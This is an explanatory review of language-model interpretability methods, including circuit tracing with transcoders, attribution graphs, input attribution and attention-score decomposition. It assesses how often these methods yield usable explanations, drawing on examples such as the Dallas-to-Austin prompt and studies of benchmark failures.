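# Which prompts interpretability methods can explain and what the failures have in common

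## What are circuit tracing and feature attribution, and when is their output an explanation?

Circuit tracing and feature attribution are methods for finding out how a language model arrived at a particular output. Both are interpretability methods, which try to describe the inner workings of trained models in terms people can follow. Circuit tracing produces a diagram of the intermediate steps between a prompt and one word of the reply. Feature attribution is an older and broader family of methods that score the words of the prompt, or parts inside the model, by how much each contributed to the output.

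The best-known form of circuit tracing comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The second paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continues with "Austin", to which it gives a probability of 98%. It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital, as a person would, or it might have memorised from its training text that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Both routes produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

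### Tokens, layers, attention and MLPs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most layers have two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. At the final "is", for example, it computes a set of weights over the earlier tokens, called the attention pattern, and copies information from them in those proportions. The MLP then processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the vector at that position.

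Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector after layer $i$ is a running sum,

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention and $m^{(i)}$ the output of the MLP. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the sum at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token it knows, and converts the logits into probabilities.

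### Neurons and features

Trying to understand a model by working out what each active neuron stands for mostly disappointed the people who tried it, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also point out in *circuit-tracer* that neurons often have some activation above or below zero, which makes it hard to say when one is "on".

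Researchers therefore train an added network that re-expresses the model's activity in a larger set of units, often at least 32 times as many, with only a few active at once. These units are called features, and many stand for one recognisable concept. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature responds to phrases meaning "capital" in several languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. One type of added network, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations it receives. Another, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place.

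The case against neurons now looks weaker than it did in 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. When they measured the neurons before the mixing, the circuits (subsets of the model's parts that account for a behaviour) were about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better scoring method, about 200 neurons in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, though, and transcoder features scored well above neurons on automated measures of interpretability in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues.

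### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt and one output token, of how strongly inputs and features influence one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later layer. At layer $\ell$ it reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes feature activations

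$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

where $W_{enc}$ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then predicts the MLP's output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training reduces the squared gap between this prediction and the true MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. Training is the step that takes the most compute, an estimated 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre chip) for an open model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

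Next, the researchers replace all the MLPs with the transcoder to get the replacement model. On its own, this model drifts from the original because the errors in one layer feed into the next. In an 18-layer research model, the best version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of a varied set of test prompts. To correct the replacement model for each prompt they study, the researchers run the original model, record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and position, and add that difference back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no incoming edges and can't be interpreted.

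The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors that rescale vectors between layers, fixing both at their values from the original run. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what attention carried from one token to another but not why it drew on that token. The resulting model, called the local replacement model, matches the original's output on this prompt exactly. The error nodes would guarantee this match for any features at all, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

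Freezing makes the influence between features easy to calculate. Attention's output is a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, and once the weights are constants, doubling a vector doubles its contribution. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ then reduces to a product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

in which $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is a linear weight. To find the weight, one follows every route by which the source's output can reach the target's input, either straight along the residual stream or through frozen attention, and adds up the strengths of the routes. Influence that passes through a third feature does not count towards this edge. It appears in the graph as a path of two edges.

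The edges that lead into a feature add up to its pre-activation, which is its input before the JumpReLU threshold applies. The reason lies in the running sum. A feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at its position. The residual stream is in turn the sum of what the token embeddings (the prompt's initial vectors), the earlier features and the error nodes have contributed, some of it by way of attention. A weighted sum of a sum splits into one term for each contributor, and each term is one incoming edge:

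$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 connects to a "Texas" feature with weight 1.5, which makes an edge of 6. A "state" feature adds 2 and an error node subtracts 1. The pre-activation of the "Texas" feature is then 7, which is above its threshold of 3, so the feature is active. Without the "Dallas" edge, the pre-activation would be 1 and the feature would stay off.

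Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, and most of them hardly matter. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that those leading into each node sum to one. Call the resulting table of edges $N$. The total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the first term counts direct edges, the second counts paths of two edges, and so on. They keep the nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence on the output and then thin out the edges in a similar way. Typically this leaves about ten times fewer nodes, at the cost of a 20% loss in the behaviour explained.

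How many nodes to delete is a subjective choice, and the researchers call their own thresholds arbitrary. They measure what is lost with a completeness score, which is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes or deleted nodes. On one prompt about an acronym, a lenient setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87, the default kept 55 and scored 0.70, and a stricter setting kept 27 and scored 0.58.

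A person still has to interpret what remains. Researchers label each feature from the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes, then merge features that seem to play the same role into supernodes. These choices depend heavily on judgement. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph responds to landmarks in central Texas, but its strongest direct effect is to promote the token "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues put it in a group called "say Austin" rather than the one called "Texas".

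Fully annotating a single graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which uses a language model to group the features instead. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features with a program that uses two measurements: how much each prompt token contributed to a feature's activation, and how much the feature contributed to each candidate output. The program recovered the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, although a person still had to choose the number of groups.

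### The Dallas graph and its tests

In the finished graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate the "Texas" group. In parallel, the "capital" features activate "say a capital", a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group. The graph also has an edge that runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model uses a memorised association alongside this two-step reasoning.

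All of this describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the activation of a group of features inside the original model and observing what happens downstream. Lindsey and colleagues set groups to minus two times their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" shut down "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model's top answers became Albany, at 34%, and Sacramento, at 33%. Both are capitals of the wrong states, as one would expect if the model had kept the request for a capital but lost the information about which state.

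The researchers got stronger evidence by swapping features between prompts. They ran the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a "California" group where "Texas" had been. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" at twice its usual strength, the model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Georgia's features produced "Atlanta" with a probability of 78%. Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but only at eight times the usual strength, perhaps because the circuit fits American states better than other territories.

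The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its features were still active during the swap, so the shortcut was evidently too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" under these conditions. It is harder to say how much the shortcut contributes on the untouched prompt, because a setting of minus two pushes against the Texas step as well as removing it. Interventions have other limits as tests. For example, the set-up forces some of the predicted direct effects to appear, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer.

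The Texas step seems to appear in more than one model and with more than one method. Arora, Wu and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts of the same form, half about American states and half about countries, for Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. Their program found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but the program missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Setting the middle group to zero made the right answer less likely and doubling it made the right answer more likely, even on prompts the model had at first got wrong.

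### Input attribution

Input attribution has the simpler aim of finding which tokens in the prompt pushed the model towards an output and which pushed it away. Older papers also call this feature attribution, where a "feature" is a piece of the input. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate a token's effect.

Perturbation-based methods change or mask parts of the prompt and record how the output changes. They need no access to the model's internals. A well-known example is SHAP, which bases its scores on the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint payoff among players in game theory. Because parts of a prompt can matter in combination, these methods can require many runs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note that a complete causal account of $n$ components needs an intervention on every subset, or $2^n$ runs. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens,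 so it would need roughly 1,000 runs. A page of text would need far too many to run without approximation, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the computation SHAP requires on long texts as a limit on its use.

Gradient-based methods are much cheaper. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all tokens at once. Input-times-gradient multiplies this rate by the distance between the actual input and a reference input:

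$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the Dallas prompt, $x'$ could be the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and $\ell$ the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change because it measures the rate of change at only one point. Integrated gradients refines the method by averaging the gradient over many points on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. It needs more passes, and Arora, Wu and colleagues describe it as noisy on deep models.

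Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, one layer at a time, over the units that produced it. It needs a rule for each nonlinear operation. The version that Arora, Wu and colleagues use holds the attention weights and similar factors fixed at their values on the prompt and halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied, so the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

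Edges in an attribution graph are computed in a similar way, by multiplying an activation by a gradient with the nonlinear parts frozen. Input attribution connects the prompt directly to the output and gives one number per token, whereas the graph also includes what lies between. In the Dallas case, the two-step route and the shortcut both begin at the token "Dallas", so we would expect a high score for "Dallas" under either hypothesis, and no list of token scores for this prompt could distinguish them.

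Token scores are still useful if you only want to know which part of a prompt the output depended on, though they work best when it depended on a few words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that every method except its own became much worse on IMDb film reviews, where many words together convey the sentiment.

### Usable explanations, plausible stories and "satisfying insight"

An explanation is usable if it names intermediate steps and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those steps in the original model. A list of token scores doesn't qualify because it names no intermediate steps. An untested graph doesn't qualify either, however sensible it looks, because a graph by itself describes the replacement model.

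The Dallas account qualifies as an explanation because it includes Texas as a step and implies that replacing Texas with California should yield Sacramento, as it did. The account is also stronger because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

An explanation can be usable without being complete. The Dallas diagram leaves out the error nodes and everything removed by pruning, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its public tools, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

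Nor is it enough for a circuit to do well on the standard numerical test. Faithfulness, in the sense common in this literature, compares the behaviour of the circuit alone with that of the whole model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every component outside the circuit set to its average activation, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all components set that way. A value near 1 means that the chosen parts suffice to produce the behaviour, but a set of 200 neurons can score close to 1 without anyone knowing what the neurons do. As Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *ADAG*, much of the work of making a circuit understandable begins only after someone has found and verified it.

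A plausible story has the opposite defect, because it is easy to read but nothing ties it to the computation. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model. A model asked how it arrived at "Austin" could well reply that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the reply would read the same even if the model had used only the shortcut. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) separates such self-explanations from attribution because a rationale justifies an output without isolating the inputs that influenced it. Researchers can also produce plausible stories, such as a set of well-labelled supernodes with arrows between them that no intervention has confirmed.

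Lindsey and colleagues use a looser standard when they estimate how often their method succeeds. They write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that the proportion is difficult to quantify precisely. This is their own judgement from reading the graphs, and they give no threshold for it. They might count a graph as satisfying before anyone has tested it by intervention. They might also leave out a usable explanation because the graph passed every test but taught them nothing they cared to know. The share of prompts with a usable explanation could therefore be smaller or larger than a quarter.

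## How often do the methods work, and on what kind of prompt?

The figure of about a quarter is Lindsey and colleagues' judgement of their own graphs for one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They don't say how many prompts they tried or how they picked them, and they published no list that would let anyone repeat the count. Even if the prompts were a fair sample, the precision of the estimate would depend on the total. Ten successes in 40 random prompts would be compatible with a true rate between 14% and 40%, while 100 in 400 would narrow the range to between 21% and 30%.

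The same paper gives one other rate, for planning in poems. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found features for a rhyme word that the model had apparently chosen before writing the line. They suggest that in the other half, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. Missing features would be a failure of the method, but if the model didn't plan, there was nothing to find. The quarter figure is ambiguous in the same way, because a graph without a clear interpretation could mean that the tool is poor or that the computation itself is convoluted.

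### The ordinary success cases

Apart from the Dallas prompt, the best-known success on an everyday task is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could also steer the ending towards "green" by intervening at the line break, but the same change at other tokens had no effect.

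Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph estimates the rough size of the sum. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The paths meet in features for 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The account therefore predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always the new value.

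Addition is unusual because a researcher can check a feature against every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly when each feature was active. The results showed that some labels they had based on text examples were wrong. For instance, they had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. On most prompts, text examples are the main evidence available, so similar mistakes could go unnoticed.

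Two more cases come from a smaller 18-layer research model. It completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has a separate path from each of the last three words to that word's first letter. It also completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and another runs from the athlete's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly weakened "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

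All of these prompts are short and have familiar content. Even the invented organisation has a name made of common words. In each case the method has to explain only one output token, even in the couplet, where the graph explains the word "rabbit" and not the whole line. The model also reaches that token in few steps. The prompts that Ameisen and colleagues wrote to exercise basic capabilities while developing the method are similar. They include 'The opposite of "hot" is', "5 + 3 =" and "Mexico:peso :: Europe:".

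Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, though the overall picture takes longer. They call much of what the reader sees along the way "boring", including features that indicate only that the prompt is about numbers. To learn which of the properties shared by the successes matters most, we would also need a comparable list of failures.

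### Counts over a stated set of prompts

Patel and colleagues come closer to a proper success rate, but their results depend heavily on the set of prompts. Their program found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. They then ran it on 1,000 snippets of one or two sentences from Wikipedia, after removing those whose next word was trivial or easy to guess. A language model rated the graphs for interest and selected ten, and the researchers found two of those interesting.

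One of the two snippets was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers, although the snippet doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already representing a river when it predicted "Fork". The other snippet was about an Academy Award, and its graph contained a separate group of features for each of several award categories. The evidence for both snippets is weaker than for the capitals, because there the researchers also changed the middle step and measured the effect on the answer.

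Two in a thousand isn't a success rate, because the researchers didn't review the other 990 graphs, and a graph can be clear without being interesting. The 97% figure doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary text either, because it comes from the capital question, the most heavily studied example in this literature. Arora and colleagues tested *ADAG* on it because earlier work had already described the circuit well. It is reassuring when a new method also finds the Texas step, but that tells us little about prompts nobody has traced. When Patel and colleagues tried their program on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already found by hand.

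### Failures on four benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, started with 926 wrong answers instead of promising examples. The answers came from open models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family on four standard benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, GAIA2 sets tasks for an agent in a simulated world of apps and messages, MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming problems. The models had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so their mistakes may differ from those of today's large models.

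To investigate why a model went wrong, the researchers needed a contrast pair, consisting of the first wrong token and a token that would have been right. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to put the answer back on the correct course. The model also had to favour the wrong token by more than 1 logit (odds of about 2.7 to 1). Roughly a fifth of the failures gave a clean pair, meaning one that met all these conditions. The counts of clean pairs in the table below are calculated by applying the paper's percentages to its numbers of failures.

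| Benchmark | Average input, in tokens | Failures | With a clean contrast pair | Lost because no valid alternative token was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 54 | 265 | 20.8% (55) | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% (51) | 68% |
| MATH | 116 | 91 | 40.7% (37) | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 169 | 270 | 19.6% (53) | 36.8% |
| All four | | 926 | 21.2% (196) | |

The lack of a valid alternative was the main reason for dropping a case on every benchmark except EvalPlus. There, 43.3% of failures dropped out earlier because the researchers couldn't identify the first wrong token. These percentages are approximate. For IFEval, the losses at all stages add up to 86.5%, which would leave 13.5% of cases rather than 20.8%. Still, the filter removed most failures before any attribution. Many mistakes don't come down to one token, and a model that lacks the skill for a task may fail whichever token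 it writes first. Tan and colleagues think they could relax the test. When they tried other contrast tokens on 12 cases, an average of about 7.5 of the 10 most influential input tokens stayed the same.

For each clean case, Tan and colleagues first used layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heat map of how much each input token pushed the model towards the wrong token over the right one. If the heat map gave no clue, they turned to a graph of how these scores flow through the layers. Its nodes are much coarser than the features in Anthropic's graphs, because each one stands for the model's entire vector at one token and one layer. They preferred this design because transcoder graphs take a lot of computation and typically handle only short prompts. Their results therefore test input attribution and a coarse kind of graph, and only indirectly test circuit tracing with transcoders.

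In one IFEval case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. The heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, whereas in a model with 4 billion parameters it did. Too little weight on a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In another case, the relevant tokens did count against the mistake, and only the graph showed how the wrong token overtook the correct one in the later layers. A third case, from MATH, remained unexplained. The model had written 1.4 as the start of its approximation of $(1.0175)^{20}$, and it ranked 0 above the correct 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining this would require tracing the calculation neuron by neuron.

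An appendix reports that input attribution explained 34 of 57 clean cases (60%) and gave no clue in the other 23. The 57 include 21 cases from IFEval, 19 from EvalPlus and 17 from MATH. The appendix describes them as all of the clean cases, but the table implies 145 for the same three benchmarks. The 57 are probably a first batch. According to the figures on agreement between the two annotators, they labelled 21, 19 and 16 cases before a meeting to settle their definitions, then 34 EvalPlus cases after it, and 19 plus 34 equals the table's count of 53 for EvalPlus. The 21 IFEval cases also come only from the smallest model, while the table lists three models for that benchmark.

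The graph probably explained few of the 23 cases that input attribution did not. The annotators sorted every explained case by its pattern of failure, and the first batch had 35 such cases, only one more than the 34 that input attribution explained by itself. Some labels may have changed after the meeting, so the difference is approximate. Somewhat more than a third of the batch was left with no explanation from either method. By benchmark, the explained cases were 18 of 21 for IFEval, 5 of 16 for MATH and, with both rounds included, 36 of 53 for EvalPlus.

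If these rates hold for all the clean cases, the two methods together explained about 95 of the 626 failures on those three benchmarks. For GAIA2, Tan and colleagues report that input attribution explained a majority of the 51 clean cases, or at least 26. So 196 of the original 926 failures had a clean contrast pair, and the methods explained between roughly 120 and 145 of those, or about one in seven of all the failures.

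Input length was evidently not the main obstacle for input attribution. The GAIA2 inputs were more than 200 times as long as IFEval's, yet the share of clean pairs was nearly the same and most of the clean cases had an explanation. MATH had the highest share of clean pairs but the lowest share of explanations. A wrong digit is easy to locate, but its cause can be a calculation that no single input token accounts for.

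"Explained" is also a fairly weak standard here, since it often means only that the annotators could see a token with too much or too little weight, which falls short of a usable explanation. In a separate test on 60 random failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens, fewer than two on average, always stopped the model from repeating its mistake. Yet the annotators had found no clue in 40% of the heat maps in the batch of 57. Token scores can evidently help change an output without showing why the model produced it.

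The annotators often disagreed at first about whether a failure had an explanation. Before their meeting, they gave the same verdict on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Agreement on the later EvalPlus cases rose to 88%. "Satisfying insight" is an even looser criterion, so another team reading Anthropic's graphs might well have reported a noticeably different figure from a quarter.

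### How much of a graph runs through features

Automatic scores avoid this dependence on the reader. Ameisen and colleagues computed them for 260 short passages from a public collection of text, including one from a patent about an optically coupled fibre. They kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The scores therefore cover more ordinary text than the case studies do, but they exclude the model's mistakes.

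The completeness score checks for error nodes only one step back from each important node. A stricter measure, the replacement score, follows the influence all the way back from the output until it ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node. The score is the share that ends at the prompt:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e},$$

where $t$ is the output token, $e$ runs over the tokens of the prompt, and $B$ is the table of total influence from the pruning step, computed here on the full graph. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. In other words, 39% of the influence on "telephone" came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

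The replacement score is lower because the chance of meeting an error node grows with every step. If a share $c$ of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, then roughly $c^L$ avoids them over $L$ steps. For a short analogy about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. With the completeness scores above, these lengths give $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the measured replacement scores even though the lengths come from a different prompt. With an average path of six steps, a completeness of 0.80 would give a replacement score of about 0.26. This is one reason to expect better graphs when the model needs few steps to reach its answer.

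Newer transcoders score at least as well. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the averages over 100 prompts range from 0.58 to 0.62 for replacement and from 0.89 to 0.90 for completeness, depending on the design. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Scores from different models and prompts aren't directly comparable, so these numbers don't show which transcoder is best.

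Scores this high are compatible with a success rate of a quarter, and with Anthropic's statement that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts. The scores count any influence that passes through features, even if a person can't tell what those features stand for or keep track of hundreds of them at once. They also don't account for what a graph leaves out because its attention patterns are frozen.

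## What is missed when the answer depends on what the model attends to?

An attribution graph treats the attention patterns as constants, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. This hardly matters for the Dallas prompt, where it is obvious why the model drew on the word "Dallas" and the interesting part is what it did next. On other prompts, the model's main task is picking the right token to draw on. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, in which treating attention as constant made their graphs "essentially useless".

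The attention part of a layer has many units, called heads, that run in parallel. In each head, the QK circuit (named after the query and key vectors it compares) sets the attention pattern, and the OV circuit (for output and value) determines what information the head copies. An attribution graph captures only the OV circuits. It also sums the contributions of all the heads that connect two features, so a reader can't see which heads carried the information.

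### Copying a name and choosing option B

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this answer is little more than an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which is correct but doesn't explain why the model copied this word and not another. Researchers already had a good idea of why from work on tiny models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Those models contain induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the current token's last occurrence. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it last time. Older methods could show this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a regression.

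The gap is more serious when nobody can guess the mechanism. When the model is asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It would trace the answer to the same places if the model always picked the middle option. The researchers searched manually and found three features that respond to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter. The graph had not shown how they led the model to B.

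Frozen attention can also make a token look unimportant. In the graph for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the graph can't show. Input attribution methods that hold attention weights fixed also miss this kind of influence.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

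Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current token and a key vector from the residual stream at each earlier token. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that earlier token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the attention pattern.

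Before the softmax, the score is linear in the query and linear in the key. If sparse autoencoders have re-expressed the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features, one can therefore multiply out the two sums:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, w_{ij} + \text{(bias and error terms)}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q v_i)\cdot(W_K v_j)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the current token, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the earlier token, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of the two features. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of its query and key vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion and notes that the weights $w_{ij}$ come from the model's parameters alone, apart from an approximation for normalisation, so only the activations change from prompt to prompt.

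In an example with invented numbers for the question about the war, a feature for "about to give a multiple-choice answer" has activation 2 at the last token. At "1945", a "correct answer" feature has activation 3 and a "year" feature has activation 1.

| At the last token | At "1945" | Calculation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about to answer" | "correct answer" | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3 |
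| "about to answer" | "year" | 2 × 1 × (−0.25) | −0.5 |
| constant bias | "correct answer" | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 4 |

At "1776" and "1865" only the "year" feature is active, so each scores −0.5. A softmax over these three positions gives "1945" a weight of $e^{4}/(e^{4}+2e^{-0.5})$, or about 98%. The table shows that the model attends to "1945" mostly because something earlier has marked it as correct.

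Earlier work had already used the expansion. For example, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) finds a circuit with transcoders, then interprets the important attention scores in it. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find which heads to examine. For each edge, they compute each head's loading, which is the share of the edge that the head carries. The loading is large if the head attends strongly from the target's position to the source's and its OV circuit turns the source feature's direction into the target feature's direction.

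Loadings are impractical to compute in the original graphs because an edge can span many layers, and at each layer the information can pass through any head or skip them all. With 30 heads per layer and four layers in between, there are $31^4$, or more than 900,000, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge runs through a chain of heads. This design loses the main advantage of transcoders, which is that influence through the MLPs is linear. The explanation of an MLP step may now be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied. The researchers also tried two designs that kept more of the original approach, but error nodes dominated the resulting graphs.

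### Which graphs became readable

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the new method finds two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding title and records that Sally is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general, and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they fed into the attention scores of the selected heads. The model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead.

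The test needed changes in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changes in fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. If so, intervening on a single head could make it wrongly appear to have played no part.

The multiple-choice graph also improved, but it explains only one more step. Heads that carry information from option B attend to "correct answer" features. They always do this to some extent, but more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues report confirming this mechanism by suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C. The graph only partly explains why the model marked 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 as the end of the war appear to combine with features for "end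 of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the rest of the explanation.

The method also better explained how the model produces opposites. In the original graph for the French prompt "Le contraire de "petit" est", features for "small" led to features for "large", but the graph didn't show what reversed the meaning. The new analysis found that a limited set of heads carry these edges, and that their attention scores depended partly on "opposite" features at the current token. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to produce words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

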